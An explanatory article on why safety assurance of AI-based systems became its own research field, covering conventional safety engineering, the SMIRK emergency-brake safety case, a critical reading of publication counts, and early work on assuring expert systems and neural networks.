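# Why the safety assurance of AI-based systems became a research problem of its own

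## How engineers show that a system is safe

The safety assurance of AI-based systems is a field of engineering research on machines that can hurt people and that learn part of their behaviour from data instead of following written rules. By the 2010s, engineers in aviation, rail, nuclear power and car-making had standards for ordinary software safety and decades of practice. A growing number of researchers then concluded that these methods do not carry over to learned components, the parts trained on data. Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, found 329 publications that deal directly with the problem, with a sharp rise from 2016 onwards.

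McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues are among the milder critics of the established methods. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, they argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous machines but need supplementing, especially where machine learning is used for perception and decision-making. How much has to change depends on what the established methods require and what kind of evidence engineers accept under them.

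### Hazard, risk and assurance

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Pacemakers and flight controls are obvious examples. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, also includes compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, when engineers use them to build safety-critical products.

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions, inside the system or outside it, that could cause harm. A missing stall warning is a hazard, but it leads to an accident only if the aircraft also slows too far. Engineers judge risk by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is. *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012) gives the table that the US Department of Defense uses to combine the two. An accident that could cause a death, or a loss of more than $10 million, counts as "catastrophic".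 If such an accident is unlikely but possible within the life of one item, the risk is "serious". If it is so improbable that one may assume it will never happen, the risk is still "medium", and only eliminating the hazard lowers it further.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019), in *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, define assurance as "justified confidence or certainty in a system's capabilities, including its safety". Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe it as "demonstrating confidence in a system's safety". Silva Neto and colleagues extend the term to all the activities, means and methods, throughout a system's life, that support an argument that it meets its safety requirements. This broader definition suits learned components better because it covers the system's whole life. Habli and colleagues give the example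 of a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis. They argue that nobody can fully establish its safety at the design stage, because treatments change and the program's advice alters the setting it works in.

Verification checks a product against its written requirements, while validation checks it against its actual use. NASA describes verification as ensuring that "you built it right" and validation as ensuring that "you built the right thing". *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, describes an accident that illustrates the difference. An Airbus A320 must not deploy its spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) or its thrust reversers in the air. The software released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It released the reversers only if the weight condition was met.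 In September 1993, a Lufthansa crew landing at Warsaw in heavy rain banked right to counter a crosswind, but the wind was actually a tailwind. Only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel slid over the water without spinning up, so neither condition was met. The pilot could not override the software. The aircraft hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people aboard died. Verification could not have revealed the fault because the software met its specification. The fault was in how the specification translated "on the ground" into weights and speeds.

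Certification is the formal step: an authority or another third party accepts that a system meets a defined standard.

### From a hazard to a tested line of code

An emergency brake for cars, for example, can work by a written rule. A radar measures the distance to the object ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. The program divides the distance by the speed to get a time to collision, and applies full braking if the result is below four seconds. At 70 km/h, with a stationary object ahead, braking starts at a distance of about 78 metres.

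Work on such a brake starts with hazard analysis. In fault tree analysis, engineers reason backwards from a feared event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team reviews the design, asking what happens if some quantity is too high, too low, late or missing. At this stage, engineers treat the software as a black box. They would find at least two ways the brake could hurt people. It could fail to act when a pedestrian is ahead, or it could brake hard when the road ahead is clear and cause the car behind to hit the braking car.

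Engineers derive safety requirements from each hazard, and Hawkins and colleagues want these to describe the specific failure. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient at a set rate, suffered from "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered 10 mL an hour could get 100. A requirement to ignore a second press within some fraction of a second would have led engineers to look for this fault, which a requirement that the software be correct would hardly have done. A tester can also check the more specific requirement.

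Engineers next determine the integrity level, a grade of required rigour that depends on how dangerous a failure would be. General industry calls it a SIL, carmakers an ASIL and aviation a DAL. According to *Software Safety Assurance and Standards* (2025), a blog summary of the paper by Hawkins and colleagues, the SIL depends on how much risk reduction the function must deliver, the DAL on severity, and the ASIL partly on whether the driver could still control the car.

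The grade also depends on what backup the software has. Hawkins and colleagues compare two cases. If the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, the crew may lose control of the aircraft and have no backup, so Boeing needed the highest level of assurance, and its evidence included triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, a separate hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down. Since the two systems are unlikely to fail together, the engineers could accept a lower grade for the computerised one. Researchers later tried the same approach with learned components, putting a simple conventional limit around a complicated part.

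Software is awkward to grade for safety. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) observe in *Software safety* that engineers typically specify the safety integrity of a whole system in numbers such as failure rates. Such numbers make sense for a relay, which wears out, but a software fault is present from the start and appears whenever an input triggers it. In practice, a higher grade for software therefore mostly means more thorough work, such as stricter testing and reviewers who are independent of the programmers.

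Designers then split the requirements into finer ones and assign them to modules, and programmers write the code. At each step they record a link, a practice called traceability, so that anyone can follow a requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, or start from a line of code and find out why it exists. Reviewers must check the design and the code both for mistakes and for hazards that the design itself created. For example, the software on a Boeing 777 that flew out of Perth in 2005 had correctly excluded a broken accelerometer years earlier, but it did not keep the exclusion after a restart. When the spare failed too, the software used data from the broken accelerometer again, and the autopilot became dangerous enough that the pilot had to disengage it.

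Engineers draw the sequence as a V and call it the V-model. The left arm runs down from system requirements through software requirements and design to the code. The right arm runs up through testing. Engineers test each small unit against its detailed design, then the assembled parts against the architecture, and finally the complete system against the original requirements. Matching each level on the left with tests on the right only works if someone can state at each level what the level below should do.

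For the written brake rule, a tester would try 3.9 seconds and 4.1 seconds and expect braking in the first case only. Structural coverage measures how much of the code such tests have exercised. The weakest version counts the statements that ran. A stronger one requires every "if" to come out both true and false, and the strictest in common use requires testers to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. The Warsaw spoiler logic had two conditions joined by "or", so this would take three tests: weight alone releases the spoilers, wheel speed alone releases them, and with neither they stay shut. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a requirement lacks a test or somebody wrote code that no requirement called for. Coverage cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong, however, and the A320 software would presumably have passed all three tests.

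Engineers knew the limits of testing long before machine learning. Knight recounts that the Sizewell B protection software passed only 48% of its test cases, and that for many of the rest the testers could not tell whether the result was right. A test is of little use without an independent way of knowing the correct answer. Knight also considers it impossible to verify extremely dependable systems by testing. Civil aviation, for example, works with targets on the order of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years. Much of the confidence in such software therefore has to come from people who have read it and can explain why each part is there.

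### The safety case

In many industries, all of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator was to set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant, was to work out how to reach it and argue that it had done so. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted the practice after their own disasters in the late 1980s.

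The argument matters because someone has to explain which hazard each test report bears on and which assumptions it rests on. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) asks for an argument that is "indefeasible", roughly one that no further information would overturn.

Engineers often draw long arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to keep them readable. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. A GSN diagram starts from a goal, which is a claim such as "the emergency brake is acceptably safe on country roads". A strategy below it, such as arguing over each hazard in turn, divides the goal into smaller ones ("the brake does not engage on an empty road"), until each branch ends in a "solution", the GSN term for a piece of evidence. Context boxes at the side hold the assumptions, such as the speeds and weather that the claim covers.

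The evidence that safety cases work is weaker than their wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible, and that critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence for their effectiveness. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed that preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Conventional methods therefore rest partly on trust and experience, and it would be unfair to expect learned components to come with a proof of safety that ordinary software never had.

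### Two emergency brakes

The written-rule brake's weakness is that it would also stop for a traffic cone. To brake only for people, the car has to recognise a person in a camera image. Nobody has managed to write a satisfactory rule for that, so developers use a neural network instead.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in an image as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each unit in the first layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple curve to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces an answer, such as a box around part of the image and a score for how likely it is to contain a pedestrian. To train the network, developers feed in images with the pedestrians already marked, and an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the answers and adjusts the weights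 slightly to reduce it. Generalisation means that the network also gives good answers on images that were not in the training set, which is necessary on a road because practically every image there is new. Sometimes a network fails to generalise because it has fitted the peculiarities of its training examples too closely. Engineers call this overfitting.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a brake of this kind and published its complete safety case. SMIRK keeps the radar and the four-second threshold. When the time to collision falls below that threshold, a trained pedestrian detector examines the camera image, and the car brakes only if the detector reports a person. Their hazard analysis found the same two hazards as for the simple brake. A missed pedestrian is very likely to die, though the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking" is somewhat less severe,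 but the driver cannot counteract it.

Unlike the four-second rule, which is either satisfied or not, the detector's requirements limit how often it may fail. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of runs of five consecutive frames, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. To check these rates, the team needed verification images that had not been used in training. It also added a "safety cage", a mechanism that rejects images too unlike the training data. A reviewer can read the four-second rule in a minute and can also inspect the detector's weights, but will not find a definition of a pedestrian in them.

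Borg and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They warn against putting it in a real vehicle. The safety case for the detector still required 34 artefacts, from data requirements to test logs.

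## Three waves of research, and what the publication counts show

Until 2015, researchers published at most four papers a year on assuring the safety of AI in safety-critical systems, but in 2021 they published 84. Both figures come from Silva Neto and colleagues, who place the increase in a longer history of three "waves" of research combining AI and safety.

Silva Neto and colleagues date the first wave to the mid-to-late 1980s. It dealt mostly with knowledge-based systems, which reason from the rules of human experts. These programs advised operators, for instance by reporting possible faults in nuclear power plants. A second, slightly larger wave came in the early 2000s. Machine learning began to displace the rule-based programs, and more researchers tried putting AI inside the control loop, where its output acts directly on the machine. The third wave started in 2009, was larger than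 the earlier two, and grew faster from 2016. Silva Neto and colleagues attribute it mainly to cheaper sensors and computing power, which made deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) practical for complicated functions.

A periodisation like this depends heavily on which papers one counts and how one sorts them.

### The count behind the waves

On 26 August 2022, Silva Neto and colleagues searched five databases, including Scopus and Web of Science, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords met three conditions. The text had to contain a term for a safety activity or its product, such as "hazard analysis" or "safety case", along with a word like "method" or "framework". It also had to contain a term for AI, from a long list that covered both neural networks and the older expert systems. It could not contain words that pointed to unrelated fields, such as "earthquake",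 "insurance" or "drug". The researchers excluded preprints, which authors post online before peer review, because of concerns about quality.

After duplicates were removed, 5,090 papers remained. Based on their titles, abstracts and keywords, 4,112 were discarded as irrelevant and the other 978 were sorted into five groups. A paper could belong to more than one group, so the group totals add up to 1,291.

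| Group | All years | 2021 | 2022 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool for safety analysis | 414 | 59 | 32 |
| AI in safety-critical functions, with no assessment of its safety | 487 | 97 | 99 |
| Assurance of the AI itself | 329 | 84 | 72 |
| Background on AI in automated industry | 32 | 11 | 2 |
| AI in security functions that can affect safety | 29 | 6 | 6 |

A program that helps engineers estimate accident risks from old records would belong in the first group. A learned lane-changing system would belong in the second if its developers reported only how well it drove. The SMIRK emergency brake, with its published safety case, belongs in the third.

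The last column is an extrapolation. Silva Neto and colleagues multiplied the counts up to 26 August, the 238th day of the year, by 365/238, or 1.53. The factor is correct, but they give the fall in assurance papers from 84 to 72 as 10%, when it is 14%. The fall may not be real, because databases list papers with some delay and SAFECOMP, one of the main conferences on computer safety, usually meets in September, after the cutoff. Silva Neto and colleagues also contradict themselves about 2021. In one sentence they report a drop in every group except the first, and a few lines later they report a drop in the first group and a steep rise in assurance papers. Only the second version fits the rest of their discussion.

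The total of 329 is on the high side because Silva Neto and colleagues kept papers with ambiguous abstracts in the assurance group, since they planned to read every paper in that group in full. They had also placed 161 of the 329 in another group, and after reading these, they gave 73 a low grade. Without those 73, the total would be 256. About a fifth of the 329 papers do not explicitly mention AI.

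The grade, which they call the Q-index, is a whole number from 0 to 6. They gave 115 papers a 0 or 1 ("low quality"), 70 a 2 or 3, and 144 a 4 or more ("high quality"). These labels are somewhat misleading, because the grade mostly reflects how much a paper contributed to the aims of their review. The scale runs from "highly restrictive relevance" to "strong relevance", so a careful paper on a side issue could easily get a 1.

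The average grade rose from 1.0 for papers from 2015 to 3.43 for those from 2022, with dips in 2017 and 2021. (The second dip, from 3.31 to 3.08, is 7%, not 7.6% as printed.) The research may have improved, but a reviewer in 2022 would also tend to find recent papers more relevant, since they addressed questions that were current at the time. The averages before 2016 mean very little, because each is based on at most four papers.

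Antonio Silva Neto led all the sorting and grading, then discussed the results with colleagues. Readers can differ widely in such judgements. In another review, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues had two people independently judge 1,463 papers. Both accepted 163 and both rejected 1,000. They disagreed about the remaining 300, and accepted 86 of those after discussion. The choice of which papers to include was probably no clearer for Silva Neto, so the figure for any single year should be read with a wide margin of error. However, the rise from four papers to 84 is much too large to be explained by differences in judgement.

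### Two waves or three?

In discussing the publication counts, Silva Neto and colleagues describe only two waves, a period of growth from 2008 to 2014 and a much steeper rise from 2016. They treat everything up to the mid-2000s as exploratory. In their historical account, they split those early years into two waves and combine both periods of growth into a third.

The two versions are compatible, since the first is based on the number of papers and the second is also based on what kind of AI people used and what for. The first is more useful for dating the turn towards assurance, because the growth of 2008–2014 came mostly from papers that used AI as a tool for safety analysis or put it into safety-critical functions without assessing it. Someone who trains a network to help with a risk analysis has no particular reason to ask how an authority would certify a network that steers a car.

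Assurance papers were hardly part of that growth. Silva Neto and colleagues found the first one in 1994, none from 1995 to 2002, and no more than four in any year up to 2015. At most 56 of the 329 papers therefore appeared by the end of 2015, and at least 273, or 83%, are from 2016 or later. About 130 are from the last 20 months before the search. A "third wave" that starts in 2009 therefore combines two different developments, and only the later one has much to do with assuring AI. On these figures, assurance became a research problem of its own around 2016.

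### Growth compared with AI research as a whole

Almost every AI topic grew in these years, so a rising count could reflect only the growth of the field. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual collection of statistics, covers nearly the same period. AI publications worldwide rose from about 88,000 in 2010 to more than 240,000 in 2022. Between 2015 and 2022, journal papers grew 2.4-fold and conference papers 2.6-fold. Publications on machine learning, the closest comparison, grew nearly sevenfold.

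If assurance papers had grown only as fast as machine learning papers, their count would have risen from four in 2015 to at most 28 in 2022. Even the projected 72 is more than twice that. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different databases and a small change in the starting count of four would greatly change the growth rate. Stanford HAI also advises caution with publication figures. Still, the gap is wide enough that the growth of machine learning can explain only part of the rise.

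Safety engineers might also have been publishing more about assurance in general. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) covers one part of that literature, papers on reusable templates for assurance arguments, and reports an average of four a year for 2009–2013 and eight a year for 2014–2018. This is a narrow specialty, and some of its later papers are about machine learning, but a doubling is far less than the growth in publications on the assurance of AI.

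Counts are much larger for "AI safety" in a looser sense. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to pick out relevant articles from a collection of hundreds of millions. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles for 2017–2022, with yearly output growing by 315%, or roughly quadrupling. Over the same years, AI research as a whole somewhat more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. This broader field therefore also outgrew AI, though by a smaller factor. But ETO's definition includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with training data), and most of the articles probably don't concern systems such as brakes or aircraft.

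All these fields remain small. ETO estimates that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises another estimate, based on clusters of related papers, of a little over 15,000 papers on safety compared with 1.9 million on AI, or less than 1%. Assurance in the engineers' sense is far smaller. Silva Neto and colleagues projected 72 assurance papers for 2022, a year for which Stanford HAI counted about 72,000 machine-learning publications, roughly a thousand times as many.

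### Other counts, and the years after 2022

Several reviews of neighbouring topics also show a rise in the second half of the 2010s, though they disagree on the year. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) covers 37 papers, the first from 2007. The number of papers per year rises steeply from 2015, and 20 of the 37 are from 2018. Tambon and colleagues started with 13,464 search results on certifying machine learning, mainly for transport, and kept 217 papers. They found that keywords related to certification became common only after 2017. However, they looked only at papers from January 2015 to September 2020, so their count leaves out earlier work. Many of the papers they kept relate to certification only indirectly, such as those on making networks more robust, and only 14 propose a way to certify a system directly.

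Wang and Chung selected 92 of 3,087 papers for *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems* and dated the growth of interest to 2015. Thirty-five of the selected papers are about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilities that engineers mostly use to analyse the reliability of other equipment. Silva Neto and colleagues would have put many of those in their first group. The 28 papers on deep neural networks are a better comparison, and 26 of them appeared in 2017 or later.

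Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022), however, found no clear trend in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, which tracked how often certain keywords occurred in about 15,000 publications, nearly all from selected journals and conferences between 2015 and 2021. Between the first and last year, "testing" went from 72 publications to 105, "verification" from 16 to 30, and "robustness" from 6 to 27. They suggest that an unusual number of safety documents in 2016 and a drift towards more specific keywords may have obscured a trend. "Testing" is also so common in engineering that its frequency is a poor measure of research on the assurance of AI. The result is more a reason for caution about keyword counts than evidence against the rise.

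Judging by related topics, the projected dip of 2022 does not seem to have been the start of a decline. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) covers 136 studies on monitoring learned components in use. The yearly number of studies has grown since 2019 and was highest in 2024, the last full year before the search ended. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers 112 studies on safety cases for AI. Few are from before 2020, and the number grew modestly from 2021 to 2023, then sharply in 2024.

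These dates suggest that researchers worked first on testing, then on certification and monitoring, and only later in large numbers on complete safety cases. That order would be natural, since a safety case needs test results and monitoring arrangements as evidence, but it is uncertain because the reviewers used different search methods. Some of the recent safety cases also probably concern another kind of system. The foundational works in *A Structured Approach* include some on "inability" arguments, which hold that an AI system is safe because it is incapable of the harm in question, and which nobody would use for a system such as a car's brakes.

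ETO's broad count kept growing too. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles for 2018–2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. ETO's *AI safety*, a table of figures by country, extends to 2024. It lists 11,829 articles by American authors since 2019. That is 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles altogether. Growth over those years was 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India.

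### Papers that the search missed

Silva Neto and colleagues left out preprints, which probably made the rise look smaller than it was. Machine learning researchers often post their work online long before a journal publishes it, if one ever does. Wang and Chung noticed that some of the more highly cited articles in their search were preprints, and included 11. In *A Structured Approach*, preprints make up 35 of the 112 studies. Many preprints later appear in journals or at conferences, where Silva Neto and colleagues could find them, so the exclusion only delayed when those papers were counted.

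Their choice of search words is a more serious problem. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021) warns that a search for "safety" and "machine learning" can miss papers that name only a subfield, such as deep learning. Silva Neto and colleagues guarded against this with a long list of AI terms, but they also required phrases that safety engineers use. A paper on the "verification and validation of neural networks" would not appear in their results unless it also used a phrase like "safety assessment". They also lost papers by excluding certain words. The sepsis dosing program that Habli and colleagues discuss clearly involves AI safety assurance, but a paper about it would be excluded if its abstract contained the word "drug".

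Part of the rise in publications after 2016 may come from a change in wording, as researchers who had written about verifying neural networks began to call their work safety assurance. The counts don't show how much of the rise is new work. Even a change in wording would be of some interest, since researchers usually adopt a common name for a problem when they start to see it as a problem of its own.

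The effect is easiest to see in the early years. For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues used "snowballing" rather than relying on a fixed set of search words. This method suits young topics that do not yet have common terms. They started with 14 papers and followed references backwards and later citations forwards, arriving at 64 papers on verifying machine learning or analysing its safety in autonomous machines.

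Of these, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, which adjust themselves in flight. Another 25 appeared between 2013 and 2016, mostly about cars. With a limit of four papers a year and none from 2002, Silva Neto and colleagues could have found at most 20 assurance papers for 2002–2007. Borg and colleagues were already surveying engineers about the findings in July 2017, so the second peak probably ends in 2016 only because the search stopped soon afterwards.

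The earlier peak is partly due to their choice of starting papers. They chose one of the 14, a 2003 survey of work for NASA, specifically to lead them to research from the start of the millennium, and they name the choice of starting papers as a major threat to the validity of their results. But Wang and Chung, who searched by keyword, found a similar pattern. Of the 17 papers Wang and Chung list on ordinary, shallower neural networks, 12 are from 2002–2007 and only one is later.

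A small group of researchers, many of them in aerospace, had already treated the assurance of neural networks as a problem in its own right more than a decade before the rise that followed 2016, but their output then fell off. The rise was still very large. The 84 papers of 2021 are some 17 times the earlier rate of about five a year (29 papers in six years). The counts show no papers from 1995 to 2002, partly because of how the search was done. Wang and Chung's list includes a 1999 paper by Rodvold on a development process for neural networks in safety-critical applications, and a 1996 paper in which Bedford and colleagues discuss what a standard for certifying such networks would have to require.

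## Earlier attempts: expert systems and neural-network controllers

In 1988, six years before the earliest assurance paper that Silva Neto and colleagues found, NASA published a report on how engineers might come to trust AI software in an aircraft. The report dealt with first-wave knowledge-based systems, also called expert systems. Research on assuring neural networks followed in the 1990s and 2000s and ran into some of the same difficulties.

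### Advisers in control rooms and cockpits

A knowledge-based system states its developer's knowledge explicitly, whereas an ordinary program contains it only implicitly, in the steps it carries out. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, illustrates the difference with temperature conversion. A conventional programmer writes one procedure to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius and another for the reverse. The developer of a knowledge-based system writes the relation C = (F − 32) × 5/9 once, and a general reasoning program, the inference engine, works out whichever value is missing. Many expert systems held if-then rules rather than equations, and some had more than 5,000 of them.

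In a nuclear power plant, for example, a rule could link falling pressure in the cooling circuit and rising humidity in the reactor building to a leak. The program would report a possible leak, and the operators would decide what to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sponsored several meetings on expert systems for the nuclear industry. One of its reports includes papers on safety analysis, the use of past operating records and the diagnosis of plant faults with neural networks, all of which inform people rather than run the reactor.

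NASA was interested in similar advisers for pilots. In a study for the agency, the research firm BBN concluded that the most useful ones would diagnose faults or help plan the use of fuel and thrust. No such adviser was in service yet, but NASA's Langley Research Center had a prototype fault monitor. Langley also paid for the report by Rushby, who worked at the research institute SRI International.

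### How badly may the program perform?

Rushby gives four reasons to distrust knowledge-based systems. Developers often built them by tinkering, without a clear statement of what the program should do. They took the rules from experts, although psychologists had found that people often cannot report accurately how they reach their judgements. When several rules applied at once, the inference engine had to pick one, and a trivial change in the input could change its choice and lead to a very different answer. Some inference engines were also logically unsound, because their programmers had left out a check to save time.

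Testing was of limited help because, without a specification, nobody could say what counted as a failure. A wrong diagnosis of a patient or an engine might look reasonable until somebody performed an autopsy or took the engine apart. Rushby cites Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle in which customers did not demand verification because no method existed, and no method existed because developers had never been asked for verification and so had never tried it.

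Rushby proposed separating the inherent differences between AI and ordinary software from the accidental ones, which come from habit. AI developers worked with prototypes and tended to skip requirements documents, reviews and systematic tests, but nothing in the technology forced them to. Ordinary programmers also build prototypes, but that does not entitle them to release one as a product. Most of the code in an AI system, including the inference engine, is conventional. Engineers need only adapt established methods to handle the accidental differences and the conventional code. They need new methods where the task is ill-defined or where the program searches for answers by rules of thumb.

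Rushby then divided the requirements in a similar way, into service requirements and competency requirements. Service requirements cover things such as input formats and processing speed, and engineers can specify and trace them as they would for any other software. Competency requirements cover the part of the task that would take human skill. Desired competency is how well the program should perform, usually compared with an expert, and its definition may have to stay vague. Minimum competency is the worst performance allowed, which developers can sometimes define precisely.

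The example is an SRI program that planned how to load tanks, helicopters and other army equipment onto transport aircraft. An optimal plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. But a second program can check whether each plan keeps the aircraft balanced, even when crews drop the equipment by parachute and heavy vehicles move around inside the aircraft and fall out. The second program calculates the centre of gravity at every stage by multiplying each weight by its distance from a reference point, adding up the results and dividing by the total weight.

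The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the test. An aircraft weighs 40 tonnes empty and balances at its reference point. Its centre of gravity may move at most 1 metre in either direction, and the rear door is 10 metres behind the reference point. The aircraft carries a 6-tonne vehicle and a 3-tonne vehicle, and the one nearer the door leaves first. In plan A, the heavy vehicle is 4 metres ahead of the reference point and the light one is 8 metres behind it. In plan B, the light vehicle is 8 metres ahead and the heavy one is 4 metres behind. The table gives the centre of gravity in metres behind the reference point.

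| Stage | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First vehicle at the door | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| First vehicle gone | −0.52 | −0.56 |
| Second vehicle at the door | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Both plans balance perfectly at take-off. In plan A, however, the heavy vehicle leaves last, with no weight in the front to offset it, so the test program rejects the plan. It can do this without any information about how the planner produced the plan. Engineers can verify the short test program by conventional means, however complicated the planner is. Such a test is an early form of what this field calls a safety envelope, a conventional limit or monitor around a part that engineers cannot fully verify.

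A safety envelope needs a limit that an engineer can state and a program can compute. Rushby found something comparable for faults in electrical circuits. Finding a fault from its symptoms is slow, but a mathematical model can quickly calculate the symptoms of a given fault. A tester can therefore put faults into the model, pass the symptoms to the diagnostic program and check whether it finds the faults. Medicine has no such models, so testers have to compare programs with people. Experts accepted 65% of the recommendations made by MYCIN, a program that advised on treating infections. None of the nine people in the same trial, who ranged from students to faculty members, scored above 62.5%. MYCIN's score is a good result for desired competency, but it sets no limit on how harmful the other 35% of its recommendations might be.

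Rushby expected autonomous systems to face the strictest requirements, probably including consistency (equivalent inputs lead to equivalent outputs) and completeness (every input leads to some output). Purists objected that human experts are neither consistent nor complete. Rushby accepted this argument for research, but not for a program that advises pilots in an emergency, and concluded that software with the strictest requirements should show the least "AI-like" behaviour. For critical applications, Rushby wanted developers to stop using collections of rules without a causal model of the machine to support them.

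Some tasks might not need AI. In one comparison on predicting the severity of hailstorms, an expert system scored 0.38 on a measure of skill across 453 cases. A linear model, a weighted sum of a few measurements, scored 0.36 after being fitted to 75 earlier cases. Rushby does not claim that this holds generally, and points out that a linear model cannot explain its answers or recognise an exceptional case. However, such a model takes little effort to build and is easy to understand.

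### An assessor's view of neural networks

A neural network contains no written rules, so an assessor cannot check it rule by rule. In the mid-1990s, Aston University in Birmingham worked on a practical alternative with Lloyd's Register, a company whose work includes assessing the safety and quality of software. Paven (1996) derived guidelines in a master's thesis, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, and tried them on two applications. Fischer (1997) wrote a second thesis under the same title.

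The published version, *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, followed in 1997. It compares two ways of modelling a ship's engine. A conventional engineer derives equations from the physics and programs them. A neural network developer trains a network to reproduce the relationships in measurements from a running engine. Nabney and colleagues liken the training software to a compiler and the trained weights to machine code. Assessors can certify the training software by existing methods because it is small and straightforward. They can make little sense of the weights, however, so they have to judge the network itself statistically.

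Under the guidelines, an assessor checks whether the developers worked in a controlled, planned way and whether the network passed its tests and met its specification. Neither check is enough on its own. The data become part of the program, so developers have to control them like any other project document. They also have to record the random numbers used to start training, or nobody can repeat the result.

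Neural networks are much more reliable where they had plenty of training data than where they had little. Nabney and colleagues therefore recommend that safety-critical systems measure how unusual each input is, so that users can identify outputs that are probably unreliable. They also discuss "error bars", which show a range of likely values around each output and widen where the network had less training data.

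The first case study was Questar, a product that recognises sleep disorders from recordings of brain activity. It analysed a night's recording in ten seconds and gave a result for every second, whereas analysis by hand took about an hour and gave a result for every 30 seconds. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, on 7,200 samples and in clinical trials, but had set performance targets only at the end of the project. Questar tended to classify unfamiliar data as "wakefulness" and had no monitor to catch this. The developers had tried error bars, but these were unreliable on new data. Nobody knew how a different make of recorder would affect the results.

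The second was a prototype for car engines. Engine computers choose the ignition timing and the amount of fuel from tables that engineers fill in through long experiments. The engineers divide each input, such as speed or load, into 16 bands, leave many cells empty and estimate values between the measured points with straight lines. The project aimed to replace these estimates with smoother ones from a neural network. The assessors found that the project had not ranked its goals, had left its findings scattered through notebooks and had not tested an assumption about measurement noise.

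Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors could validate a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software, and that the weaknesses arose because the technology was new. Their two case studies support this only weakly. One was a diagnostic aid for clinicians and the other an early prototype, so neither tested what an authority would need before letting a network control a dangerous machine. Aston was also a partner in the engine project. The evidence that developers would accept the procedure is that the two lead engineers found it convincing. The researchers left integrity levels to later work, along with networks in a control loop, where each output changes the next input and the system can become unstable.

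### Four criteria for a safe network

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a review by Lisboa of neural networks in many safety-related industrial uses, including medicine, process control and defence. Two years later, Kurd and Kelly wrote in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that these networks had still been used only to advise people, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for their safety. Developers had mostly tried to improve performance, for instance by combining several differently trained networks. This lowered the error rate but did not show what any of the networks would do in a given situation.

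Kurd and Kelly, both at the University of York, approached the problem as someone writing a safety case would. Their top claim is that a neural network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a given setting, and they support it with four criteria.

Correct mapping means that the network's inputs lead to the outputs that the intended function prescribes. The network may cover only part of that function, as long as the developers have identified and dealt with the hazards in that part. Kurd and Kelly do not accept tests alone as evidence of correct mapping, because varying the inputs and recording how the outputs change treats the network as a black box. They want an analysis of the individual units and weights, preferably in a network whose structure gives each weight a meaning.

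Predictable and repeatable behaviour is mainly a concern for networks that keep learning in use. A network that adapts to a worn engine may lose its correct response to a cold start, because training on new examples changes the weights that produced that response. Developers have to show that further learning does not make correct outputs wrong.

To tolerate faulty inputs, the network, or a mechanism around it, must either detect and suppress an input outside the specified range or stay in a safe state despite it. SMIRK's safety cage does a similar job for camera images. Kurd and Kelly treat this criterion as optional because some applications may not need it.

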